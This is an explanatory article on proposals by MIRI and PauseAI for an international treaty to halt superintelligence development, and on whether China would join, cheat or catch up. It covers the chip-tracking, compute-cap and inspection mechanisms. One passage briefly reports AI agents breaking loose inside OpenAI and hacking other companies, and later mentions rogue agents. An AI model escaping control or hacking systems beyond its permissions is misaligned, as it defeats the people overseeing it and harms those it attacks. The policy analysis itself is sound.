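# MIRI and AI-pause advocates on a global treaty that includes China

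## The objection that China would defect

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the campaign group PauseAI want an international agreement that stops the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI calls this a halt and PauseAI calls it a pause. It would last years or decades and cover work that moves general AI towards superintelligence. People could keep using the AI they already have. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, so the agreement needs both countries. The most common objection is that China would defect by refusing to join, breaking the agreement in secret, or leaving it and racing ahead.

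### The advocates

MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was founded in 2000 and worked for most of its history on alignment, the technical problem of giving an AI goals compatible with human survival. It began to shift towards policy and public communication in mid-2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and lobbies politicians. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it the biggest activist group in the field. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute make similar demands. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, wrote *Governments Must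 Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) for TIME.

The demand has grown considerably since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Within days, Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months was far too little. Few people stood by the six-month version for long. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a debate on pausing later that year, reports that the organisers could find no one to defend it, although many participants had signed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who shares much of the worry, still calls the letter a mistake in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher argued for a worldwide halt. The book followed in September with a draft treaty on its website, and in November MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised text in *An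 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Miotti called for a ban in September 2026.

### Four claims in one objection

The objection carries most weight when it comes from someone who takes the danger seriously. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a halt even though he puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. His company is in the race, so he has an interest in the answer, but his argument doesn't depend on who makes it. He sets it out in "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay that Kahn (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* as worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei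 argues that powerful AI can't be suppressed because the recipe is so simple, essentially data and computing power. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by decree, he expects that authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is worth too much to them economically and militarily and nobody has a real means of enforcement.

Officials in Washington make the same point more bluntly. Donald Trump told reporters in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Greminger (2026) quotes the remark with some alarm in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips of two cabinet secretaries in June 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to keep the American lead over China, which he thinks trails substantially, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum talks of an "AI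 arms race" that the country cannot lose.

If China will build superintelligence whatever America does, Washington can only influence who gets there first, which becomes an argument for racing. Barnett and Scher describe a plan, based on stories by Amodei and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and uses it to establish control over AI worldwide. They grant that a central project can impose safeguards and keep the technology out of many hands. A lead may also leave time for safety work at the end. *Pause For Thought* gives the example of a West on the verge of dangerous AI with China two years behind. The West could then stop for just under two years, study systems close to the dangerous ones, and still finish first. On this view, a halt today uses up the lead when it is least useful. Barnett and Scher reply that the national project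 carries a high risk of war, lasting tyranny and loss of control of the AI itself. They rate a halt as low risk for war and loss of control, and medium risk for tyranny. Those ratings are MIRI's judgement, and someone more hopeful about alignment would rate the options differently.

Four separate claims run together in all this:

1. China would not sign.
2. China would sign and cheat.
3. China would use a halt to catch up.
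4. A Chinese superintelligence would be worse than an American one.

The claim that China would refuse to sign is about Beijing's interests, and it fits badly with the fear that China will catch up. A freeze favors whoever is behind, and the pause supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* argues that China has a stronger incentive to stop because it is losing the race. Anyone who thinks a halt would help China should therefore accept that China has a reason to sign. Holding both claims requires a further assumption, such as that Beijing expects to overtake the United States soon or does not trust Washington to keep its word.

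China could also sign a treaty and then secretly break it. In the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose listed ways to evade a pause: illegal labs could rent hardware abroad, companies could build models that fall outside the definition of "frontier", and chips could become too cheap and small to track. She was thinking mainly of private labs evading their governments. The concern is greater with China because the government itself might be running the secret project. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties don't trust each other and base their agreement on verification, which lets each party check that the others comply.

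In one version of the catch-up claim, China stays outside the treaty and races ahead. Belrose expected governments outside a pause to invest heavily in AI while they had the chance. But China could also catch up while obeying every rule. A halt stops the leader, and if the limits let less advanced countries keep progressing, the gap will be smaller when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this by listing the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. Inspections can't prevent that loss, so Americans would have to decide that the lead is worth less than what a halt protects.

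Whether a Chinese superintelligence would be worse is partly a question of values, and many people who would never defend the Chinese government still disagree about how much the builder's nationality should count. It matters only to the extent that somebody can control a superintelligence, so it makes an enormous difference if control is likely and none if superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

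### Why the advocates ask for a treaty

Pause advocates mostly reject a unilateral pause, in which one country halts whatever the others do, but much of the public argument attacks that version. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter keeps proposing a deal with China and the opponent keeps replying that America must not stop alone. The dialogue quotes PauseAI asking for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. It also quotes Yudkowsky's book, which says that major powers should declare themselves willing to halt, in large enough numbers that none of them falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at recent protests, wants a conditional pause, in which each party stops if the others do. He wants company leaders to agree to it first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

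Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China made a deal that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. These figures describe how long a lead would last, not the time to superintelligence, and the MIRI team adds that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from that. MIRI wants every country in the treaty because decades of alignment research will not fit into six months.

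### How far China trails

The six-month figure dates from November 2025, and estimates since then have varied. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

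In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broad ranking of text models at 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). This undercut the earlier estimate of a six-to-twelve-month gap. By September Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. China Daily is a state newspaper, though the 3% figure comes from an American firm. A percentage gap on a benchmark is also hard to convert into months, because the last few points can take longer to gain.

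Chinese models trail American ones by more on harder tests. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On a set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20. Many of the strongest open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. The Decoder reports an earlier estimate by the British institute that open models trail the leading models by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

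Recent reports differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on 27 November of a gap of up to nine months, with Chinese labs under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). A day later Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, wrote that commentators were arguing over whether the gap was weeks or months. A gap of two to nine months seems a fair reading, longer for difficult autonomous work, and MIRI's figure of six months falls within that range. Six months might even be too low as a forecast of how much time a unilateral pause would gain. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and if Chinese labs do depend on American models, they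 would slow down when those models stopped improving.

A lead this small is a weak basis for racing. Stopping just before the dangerous point requires a margin, and someone who knows where that point is and how large the margin is. A few months leave little room for error about either. A narrow gap also makes cheating more dangerous, since a secret Chinese project would start close to the frontier. Gul notes that dozens of Chinese firms now build competitive models, while only three American companies compete at the frontier, so there would be many more developers to monitor under an agreement. One of the Chinese firms, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, which weakens the threat of withholding American ones. Gul also thinks China cares more about practical uses than about the American pursuit of general AI. China is certainly racing to build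 models, but if Gul is right, it is less clear that it is racing to superintelligence.

### When does cheating pay?

A small calculation helps to show how the claims depend on one another. It is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has measured any of the numbers. Take a government that has signed the agreement and is thinking about a secret project. Let p be its estimate that superintelligence kills everyone, V its gain from building it first and surviving, and L its loss from extinction. Let d be the chance that others catch the project in time, and C the penalty if they do. Cheating pays if

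(1 − d)[(1 − p)V − pL] − dC > 0.

The term in square brackets is the value of a project that nobody stops, which is the prize if things go well minus the loss if they don't. If the project is detected, both drop out and only the penalty remains.

If V = 10, L = 100 and C = 5, a government that puts the risk at 5% values the unstopped project at 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so cheating is worthwhile unless d exceeds 4.5/9.5, about 47%. At a risk of 2%, the inspectors need a 61% chance of catching the cheating, and at 8% only 19%. Above roughly 9%, the project's value turns negative and the government would leave it alone even without inspections. That includes a risk of 95%, which is nearer to Yudkowsky's view. Greater fear of superintelligence can therefore partly make up for weaker inspections.

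The result is sensitive to the penalty. If the prize and the loss are ten times larger and the penalty C stays at 5, the sceptical government at 5% cheats unless the chance of detection exceeds 90%. World dominance may well be too large a prize for any sanction to match.

Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is above the 9% threshold, if one reads his civilisational catastrophe as extinction. He still wants to keep building, which is consistent because he expects the other side to build superintelligence anyway, while the calculation above assumes that it won't. Suppose the rival is certain to build it if this government holds back, with the same risk p. Holding back is then worth −pL, while racing and winning is worth (1 − p)V − pL. The extinction term is the same in both, so racing is better by (1 − p)V, which is positive whenever p is below 1. Even a government 95% sure of extinction would therefore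 race. If the government also dreads living under the rival's superintelligence, that dread adds to V.

This can reverse if racing itself raises p, which it may do because two hurried projects could be more dangerous than one. A rise of half a percentage point is enough to make racing the worse choice if p starts at 95%, but p has to rise to about 14% if it starts at 5%. A frightened government therefore has some reason not to race even if it expects others to, while a sceptical one has very little. Fear alone is not enough for either government, because each must also believe that the other has stopped, so verification has to give them that confidence as well as catch cheating.

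## Why Yudkowsky, Soares and PauseAI think China could be brought in

Yudkowsky, Soares and PauseAI expect China to cooperate for much the same reason: its leaders want to stay alive and in control, and superintelligence threatens both. They differ more over how to deal with a government that isn't persuaded. Yudkowsky and Soares would threaten force as a last resort, while PauseAI hopes to use summits, public pressure and control of AI chips.

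### The TIME article and the airstrikes

Yudkowsky's TIME article of 29 March 2023 called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He thought making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

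The article mentions China only briefly. It argues that if the United States moves first, "China needs to see that the U.S. is not seeking an advantage" and that it wants to stop a technology that would kill people in both countries. It adds that diplomats should not present anything as a conflict between national interests.

Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement drew far more attention. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

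Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, and Yudkowsky added two notes within days. In the first, he argued that all law ultimately rests on force. He thought supporters of an effective treaty should admit that it may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He meant lawful force used by states, a distinction he returned to in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026). In the second note, he said he had never proposed using nuclear weapons. The strike would be conventional, and the nuclear risk is that the target retaliates. He still supports the taboo on first use. He also wants governments to announce such threats well in advance, because he blames unclear threats for both world wars.

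Yudkowsky's example in the second note has Britain, the United States and China agreeing that large training runs might kill everyone, while Russia wants to build a cluster anyway. He argues that the three should tell Russia plainly that they will bomb the site, even if Russia says it will retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat is meant for a country that refuses to join, and China is already in the coalition, so the example doesn't explain why China would have joined.

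Yudkowsky concedes that most agreements bind only their signatories and that striking an outsider would be extraordinary. He cites Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. The comparison is loose because Iraq, unlike Israel, had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Historians also disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's weapons programme or led Iraq to continue it in secret. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to adopt his plan, but he wanted a coalition that would act against holdouts because he thought a treaty that needed every country's voluntary signature was impossible.

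### Why a frightened government would keep its word

Yudkowsky and Soares make the fuller argument in their 2025 book and on its website, where they answer the question "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?" with "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend, so whoever builds one first would gain nothing and die with everyone else. In their view, fear alone would lead a government that understood this to sign, keep its word and help police the others.

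Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the argument fails for a leader who sees different odds. They think people who worry about defection are picturing a government that sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Some state might be reckless enough to take that bet, but they say those odds are badly wrong.

But PauseAI's *FAQ* gives 5% as AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of very bad outcomes such as extinction, with a mean of about 14%. Safety researchers average 30%, with individual answers from 2% to 97%. PauseAI warns that either group may be biased, since people who fear AI go into safety work and people who like it go into building it. Even so, a president who consulted a typical AI researcher could hear the same estimate that the book treats as a failure to understand. Kraus (2025) makes a similar complaint about the book's case as a whole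 in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. This looks like the weakest part of the answer on China, because it requires the leaders of two rival countries to be more certain of doom than most of the field is.

Soares gave a partial reply in Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a conversation with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He said nobody would keep a bridge open for its benefits if it had a 25% chance of collapsing. He thinks many people in the AI companies who quote such odds of disaster would welcome a stop but doubt that one is possible. Odds of 25%, or probably 10%, are a good reason to sign a treaty. They are a weaker reason to keep obeying one, because a leader who values sole possession of superintelligence highly enough may still gamble once everyone else has stopped.

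Much therefore depends on whether leaders' estimates can change. In 2025 Soares saw little interest in a halt in Washington or Beijing, which he blamed on officials having seen only chatbots. Officials have more evidence now. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

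The evidence from China is mixed. In November the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the writer's impression is that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. The argument that building superintelligence is suicide would not sway a company with that outlook, which would see the next model as a valuable product.

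*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Perhaps Washington and Beijing could agree in advance on what would alarm them both, even if they disagree about how likely it is. This would be easier to negotiate than a halt and, I suspect, easier to win domestic support for. But it would let development continue until a warning appeared, and Yudkowsky's TIME article raised the possibility that a lab could cross a critical line without noticing.

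### What Beijing would get out of it

Bateman also asked Soares why the countries behind the United States would agree to a freeze that might leave it ahead, China a little behind and everyone else at the bottom.

Soares answered that a halt would stop only the race to superintelligence. Countries could keep their chatbots and continue developing self-driving cars and narrow medical AI, and countries without these technologies could catch up. The United States could even let other countries use its chips remotely for permitted work. This offer would have some value to a poorer country but is less attractive to China, because Washington could cut off access in any dispute.

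Yudkowsky and Soares reject an international project to build superintelligence safely, though Beijing might prefer a share in one to a ban. Their main reason, given in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, is that nobody has the technical knowledge. They write that a team of alchemists from many countries can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. Such a project would also need a ban everywhere else, to give it time.

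The advocates also worry about the people in charge, because an institute's director would have to refuse thousands of promising proposals, perhaps for decades, while scientists offered cures for cancer. They point to the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed when NASA launched it after three delays, and to Chernobyl, where operators went ahead with a test after three unsuccessful attempts. They admit to knowing less about institutions than about machine intelligence. But if they are right about the technology, they cannot offer China a share in the benefits of superintelligence. They can offer only safety from superintelligence built by others, plus whatever the parties agree to share of today's AI.

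### North Korea, Iran and the limits of force

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares propose pressure for a government that remains unconvinced. They argue that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, and said they would act in self-defence, a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't test that threat. As in the Russian example, they count China among the enforcers.

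Yudkowsky and Soares cite North Korea as evidence that even a reckless state avoids suicide. It broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never fired one at an enemy. But a nuclear weapon can sit unused for decades, so a government can build one recklessly and then behave with care. Superintelligence would not allow this, because by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account it kills everyone soon after somebody builds it. North Korea also succeeded in building its weapons, and nobody stopped it by force.

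Their other example is the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, which they present as precedent for this sort of enforcement. The strike shows that the United States is willing to bomb a programme it fears. But war with Iran followed in 2026, so the strike is poor evidence that limited force settles a dispute or stays limited. An attack on a Chinese data centre would also be much riskier, because China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

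Bateman asked Soares what happens if the defector has nuclear weapons. Soares said that good diplomacy should prevent a war. In his view, governments would rely first on self-interest, then on the treaty's monitoring, and then on non-violent sabotage modeled on Stuxnet, the computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used to damage Iran's nuclear equipment. They would use military force only if all this failed. He also wants them to say openly that they fear superintelligence at least as much as nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. Bateman observed that Stuxnet had only bought time before Israel and the United States attacked Iran anyway.

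A threat like this can fail in two ways. China may not believe that Washington would risk its own cities over a data centre, so the threat would not deter it. Or Washington may mean it, and faulty intelligence about one building could then start a nuclear war. Stating the threat clearly helps prevent miscalculation about intentions, but it can't correct a mistaken report about what is inside the building. A moratorium without exceptions would also require the United States to accept the same treatment for a secret American project, and it is hard to imagine any president saying so publicly.

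MIRI's researchers don't think threats alone are enough. Barnett and Scher examined a world in which countries slow each other's AI work through sabotage and deterrence, without a general halt, and judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable. Force can't substitute for China's consent, though it makes more sense against a small state that defies a working treaty between the great powers.

### PauseAI's route to a treaty

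PauseAI's argument for a treaty is economic. In *Building the Pause Button*, the group writes that it does not expect any single country to manage a pause, because the country that speeds up keeps the benefits while the whole world shares the danger. PauseAI therefore concentrates on the international AI summits, where the necessary governments meet. It admits that the summits have produced no meaningful regulation so far, and its protests and lobbying are meant to change that.

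PauseAI's FAQ gives three reasons to think China would be receptive. First, China regulates AI more strictly than almost any other country and, PauseAI says, did not allow chatbots until September 2023. Second, the FAQ argues that a controlling government has more to fear from something it cannot control. Third, China was the only country to mention a possible pause at a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI safety. PauseAI adds that China should want the treaty if it guarantees that other countries stop and includes enough enforcement.

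The argument depends mostly on that last condition. Strict rules for chatbots show that Beijing worries about what its citizens read, but a government can censor a model heavily while racing to build a stronger one. The point about control is more convincing, because a ruling party that tolerates no rival at home has an obvious reason to dislike a machine that could become one, even if it doesn't believe AI could cause human extinction.

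PauseAI also sees leverage in the supply chain for chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the machines reportedly contain remote kill switches. Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips. Other countries could use this supply chain to slow China if it refused a treaty, though their leverage weakens as Chinese chips improve. Using it is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's condition that China must not see a bid for advantage. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States already restrict exports from this supply chain to hold China back, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that a halt enforced through chips was the same policy with a new justification.

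PauseAI's proposal also urges individual countries to pause now, although PauseAI believes none can do it alone. These positions are compatible if the first is a demand and the second a forecast. In the meantime, a single government could record where AI chips are, license the companies that use them, and require chip designers to install firmware that makes a later pause enforceable. PauseAI's answer on China is not necessarily the policy of PauseAI US, a separate organisation that campaigns in American politics.

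In November 2026, the same question split people who favour a global pause. The writer Scott Alexander objected to a strategy he called SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defended telling companies to stop, but noted that Alexander still supports a global pause and that the practical differences are fairly small. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that a company stop first and resume training if the others didn't follow. The company's researchers would work on alignment and products while they waited.

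A country could try the same thing. With China only months behind, the United States would have to keep its trial short, or give up much of its lead to find out whether Beijing would respond. Irving also warns that a conditional promise obliges companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing. Without a treaty that let them inspect Chinese labs, American officials would have the same problem telling whether those labs had stopped.

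### MIRI in autumn 2026

By autumn, the public pressure that PauseAI had hoped for was building. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September over the risk of extinction, and that heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. MIRI responded with a post called "Meeting the moment", in which it declared that the global conversation on AI has begun. It cited the resignation, the calls for a slowdown, which more than a thousand employees had joined, and the summer's incidents with rogue agents. In a separate statement endorsed by Soares, Yudkowsky and MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, Aaron Scher noted that policymakers have only recently learned of the danger.

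Both posts are relevant to a deal with China mainly because they describe the political mood. Soares said in 2025 that the obstacle was that leaders hadn't understood. If so, a year of alarming news should make an agreement easier. MIRI makes its direct case about Beijing in a memo it updated on 13 October, where it collects Chinese statements and argues that Beijing has been open for nearly a decade to talks on governing AI worldwide.

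China's willingness to discuss governance gives the advocates firmer evidence than a prediction about how a frightened government would behave, but it falls well short of willingness to halt. Soares had granted that people could justifiably object that such statements are easy to make. He replied that a treaty doesn't require blind trust, since each side keeps the right to monitor the other. He added that the United States needs some way to stop a rogue superintelligence abroad with or without a treaty.

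### Would a treaty bind a great power?

Critics of the treaty approach doubt that international law restrains powerful states at all. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders in return for Ukraine giving up its nuclear weapons, but later invaded. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Yudkowsky would agree that a signature alone achieves little, which is why he insists on backing a treaty with force. He wants a treaty because nothing smaller covers enough of the world. The podcast Askwho Casts AI summarises his April 2026 essay as saying that closing one company or one country's data centres does nothing to change the overall course. The North Korean case is also less discouraging if the aim is delay, since 21 years passed between the country's signature and its nuclear test. Soares prefers the example of the ozone layer, which began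 to recover after countries banned the chemicals that were destroying it. That ban was easier to keep, because industry had substitutes and nobody hoped to gain global dominance from the chemicals.

The Soviet Union is a harder case for the advocates. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the programme's real scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. Because the gap between the United States and China in AI is so narrow, an AI treaty would need a way to detect a project like that within months.

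## How MIRI's draft agreement would detect and stop a defector

A secret project to build superintelligence would need thousands of specialised chips, which draw a lot of power and come from very few factories. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, relies on this to expose cheating. It would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, put nearly all AI chips under inspection so that rivals can check compliance with the cap, and restrict research that would make the cap useless.

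The draft agreement bans training a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller runs need none. The ban starts slightly below the 2025 frontier, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement, is capped at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall those models, but they can forbid large improvements to them.

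A developer whose training run needs approval must hand over its code, open its data to supervised review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and agree in writing before training starts, so either country could stop any such run in the other. The agreement also presumes that unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove what the builder intended.

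### What sixteen chips can do

Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents must go into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule leaves out almost all private owners. It also fits the training caps. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format. If a cluster achieves half its theoretical speed, sixteen chips deliver

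16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

A small unmonitored cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume an 8-bit format, which roughly doubles the speed. Either way, the cluster's owner could run experiments but would need years to reach 10^24 FLOP and break the ban.

This works only as long as algorithms don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. A month later, the same team published a much higher figure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts a gain of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. This figure is for catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed to match an existing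 model falls. The table shows how long sixteen H100s would need, at each rate, to match a model that took 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began.

| Years of progress | Threefold gain a year | Twentyfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 16 months | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 5 months | 4 days |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 4 hours |

The compute needed to train such a model falls below the 10^22 line, where monitoring starts, after a little over four years at the slower rate and about 18 months at the faster one. Shrinking the permitted cluster would help only briefly. To keep the wait at four years under threefold progress, the limit would have to drop from sixteen chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then end up checking home computers. This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as chips.

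Nobody knows the true rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds gains of several times a year, with enormous error bars. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. Some of that speed probably comes from training on the outputs of stronger models, which a halt would cut off. But progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, and another advance like that could make the caps ineffective with little warning.

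### Finding the chips

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres never train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories in the world make the main processors. But China's chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need access to Chinese plants as well as Taiwanese ones.

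Chips already in use are harder to find. The agreement's timetable puts clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters could take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days the main text gives countries to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Investigators would compare sales records with declarations, interview technicians, and look for unusual heat and power use. Burying a data centre in a mountain would not hide the deliveries it needs. MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that 10,000 chips running on diesel would need about one tank truck of fuel a day.

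Scher and colleagues think a site with 10,000 chips is fairly easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, also concludes that finding sites becomes intractable as the chip threshold falls. It reports that Epoch AI, using public sources, had located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, though it had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Intelligence agencies would presumably do better.

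Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If Beijing hid 1,000 of them, a training run on those chips would, on the assumptions above, pass 10^24 FLOP in 23 days and reach 1.6 × 10^25 in a year, about five times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. That would be a flagrant breach, but the run would still be far smaller than the largest of 2025. A hidden cluster of this size probably could not produce superintelligence with 2025 methods, but it might after several years of secret progress in algorithms.

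Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. They can measure power use, rerun samples of the declared work, or limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, which hampers training because training moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates inspections and data-centre monitoring as ready to use, but location tracking and monitoring built into the chips as lacking working prototypes. Early verification would therefore depend on people inside the buildings, but the draft agreement allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive facilities. A military data centre is an obvious place for a secret project, so this exception could make much of the other verification ineffective.

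An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, gives some independent support. It identifies workable ways to verify AI agreements but predicts severe political obstacles in areas such as AI-enabled weapons.

### Watching the researchers

The research rules cover work that would make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, let people train it outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Medical AI and other narrow applications stay legal. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

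Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's big question marks. A handful of people can work on an algorithm with ordinary computers, and satellites won't detect them. Scher worried that both governments might divert some chips and a few top scientists into secret projects before the inspectors arrived.

Insiders may be the best hope of catching such a project. The agreement cancels confidentiality contracts that would silence them, forbids retaliation, and offers asylum to them and their families. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers says whistleblower protection is easy to implement and requires no new technology. It would be easier to implement in the United States than in China. A Chinese scientist who told American officials about a state project would be relying on his own government's promise not to retaliate, and asylum would help him only if he could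 leave the country.

### When China is the suspect

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the book, handled suspected violations differently. It proposed a central agency to carry out inspections, under a council of fifteen countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and all the countries in the treaty would elect the other ten. A majority could order a challenge inspection, so China could not block one alone.

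In the November agreement, the Executive Council has two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. A technical body coordinates the work, but the two governments do much of the checking themselves. Scher and colleagues say this reflects where power lies. The arrangement also requires each side to give up as little autonomy as possible and does not hamper their spying. The change is realistic, since neither government is likely to let other countries vote to send inspectors into its military bases.

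The draft agreement gives a country suspected of breaking the rules a veto. A challenge inspection in China needs China's consent, as does a formal finding that China broke the rules. Each council member can also overrule the technical body's decisions, including any decision to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify. The United States would have the same powers if China suspected an American project.

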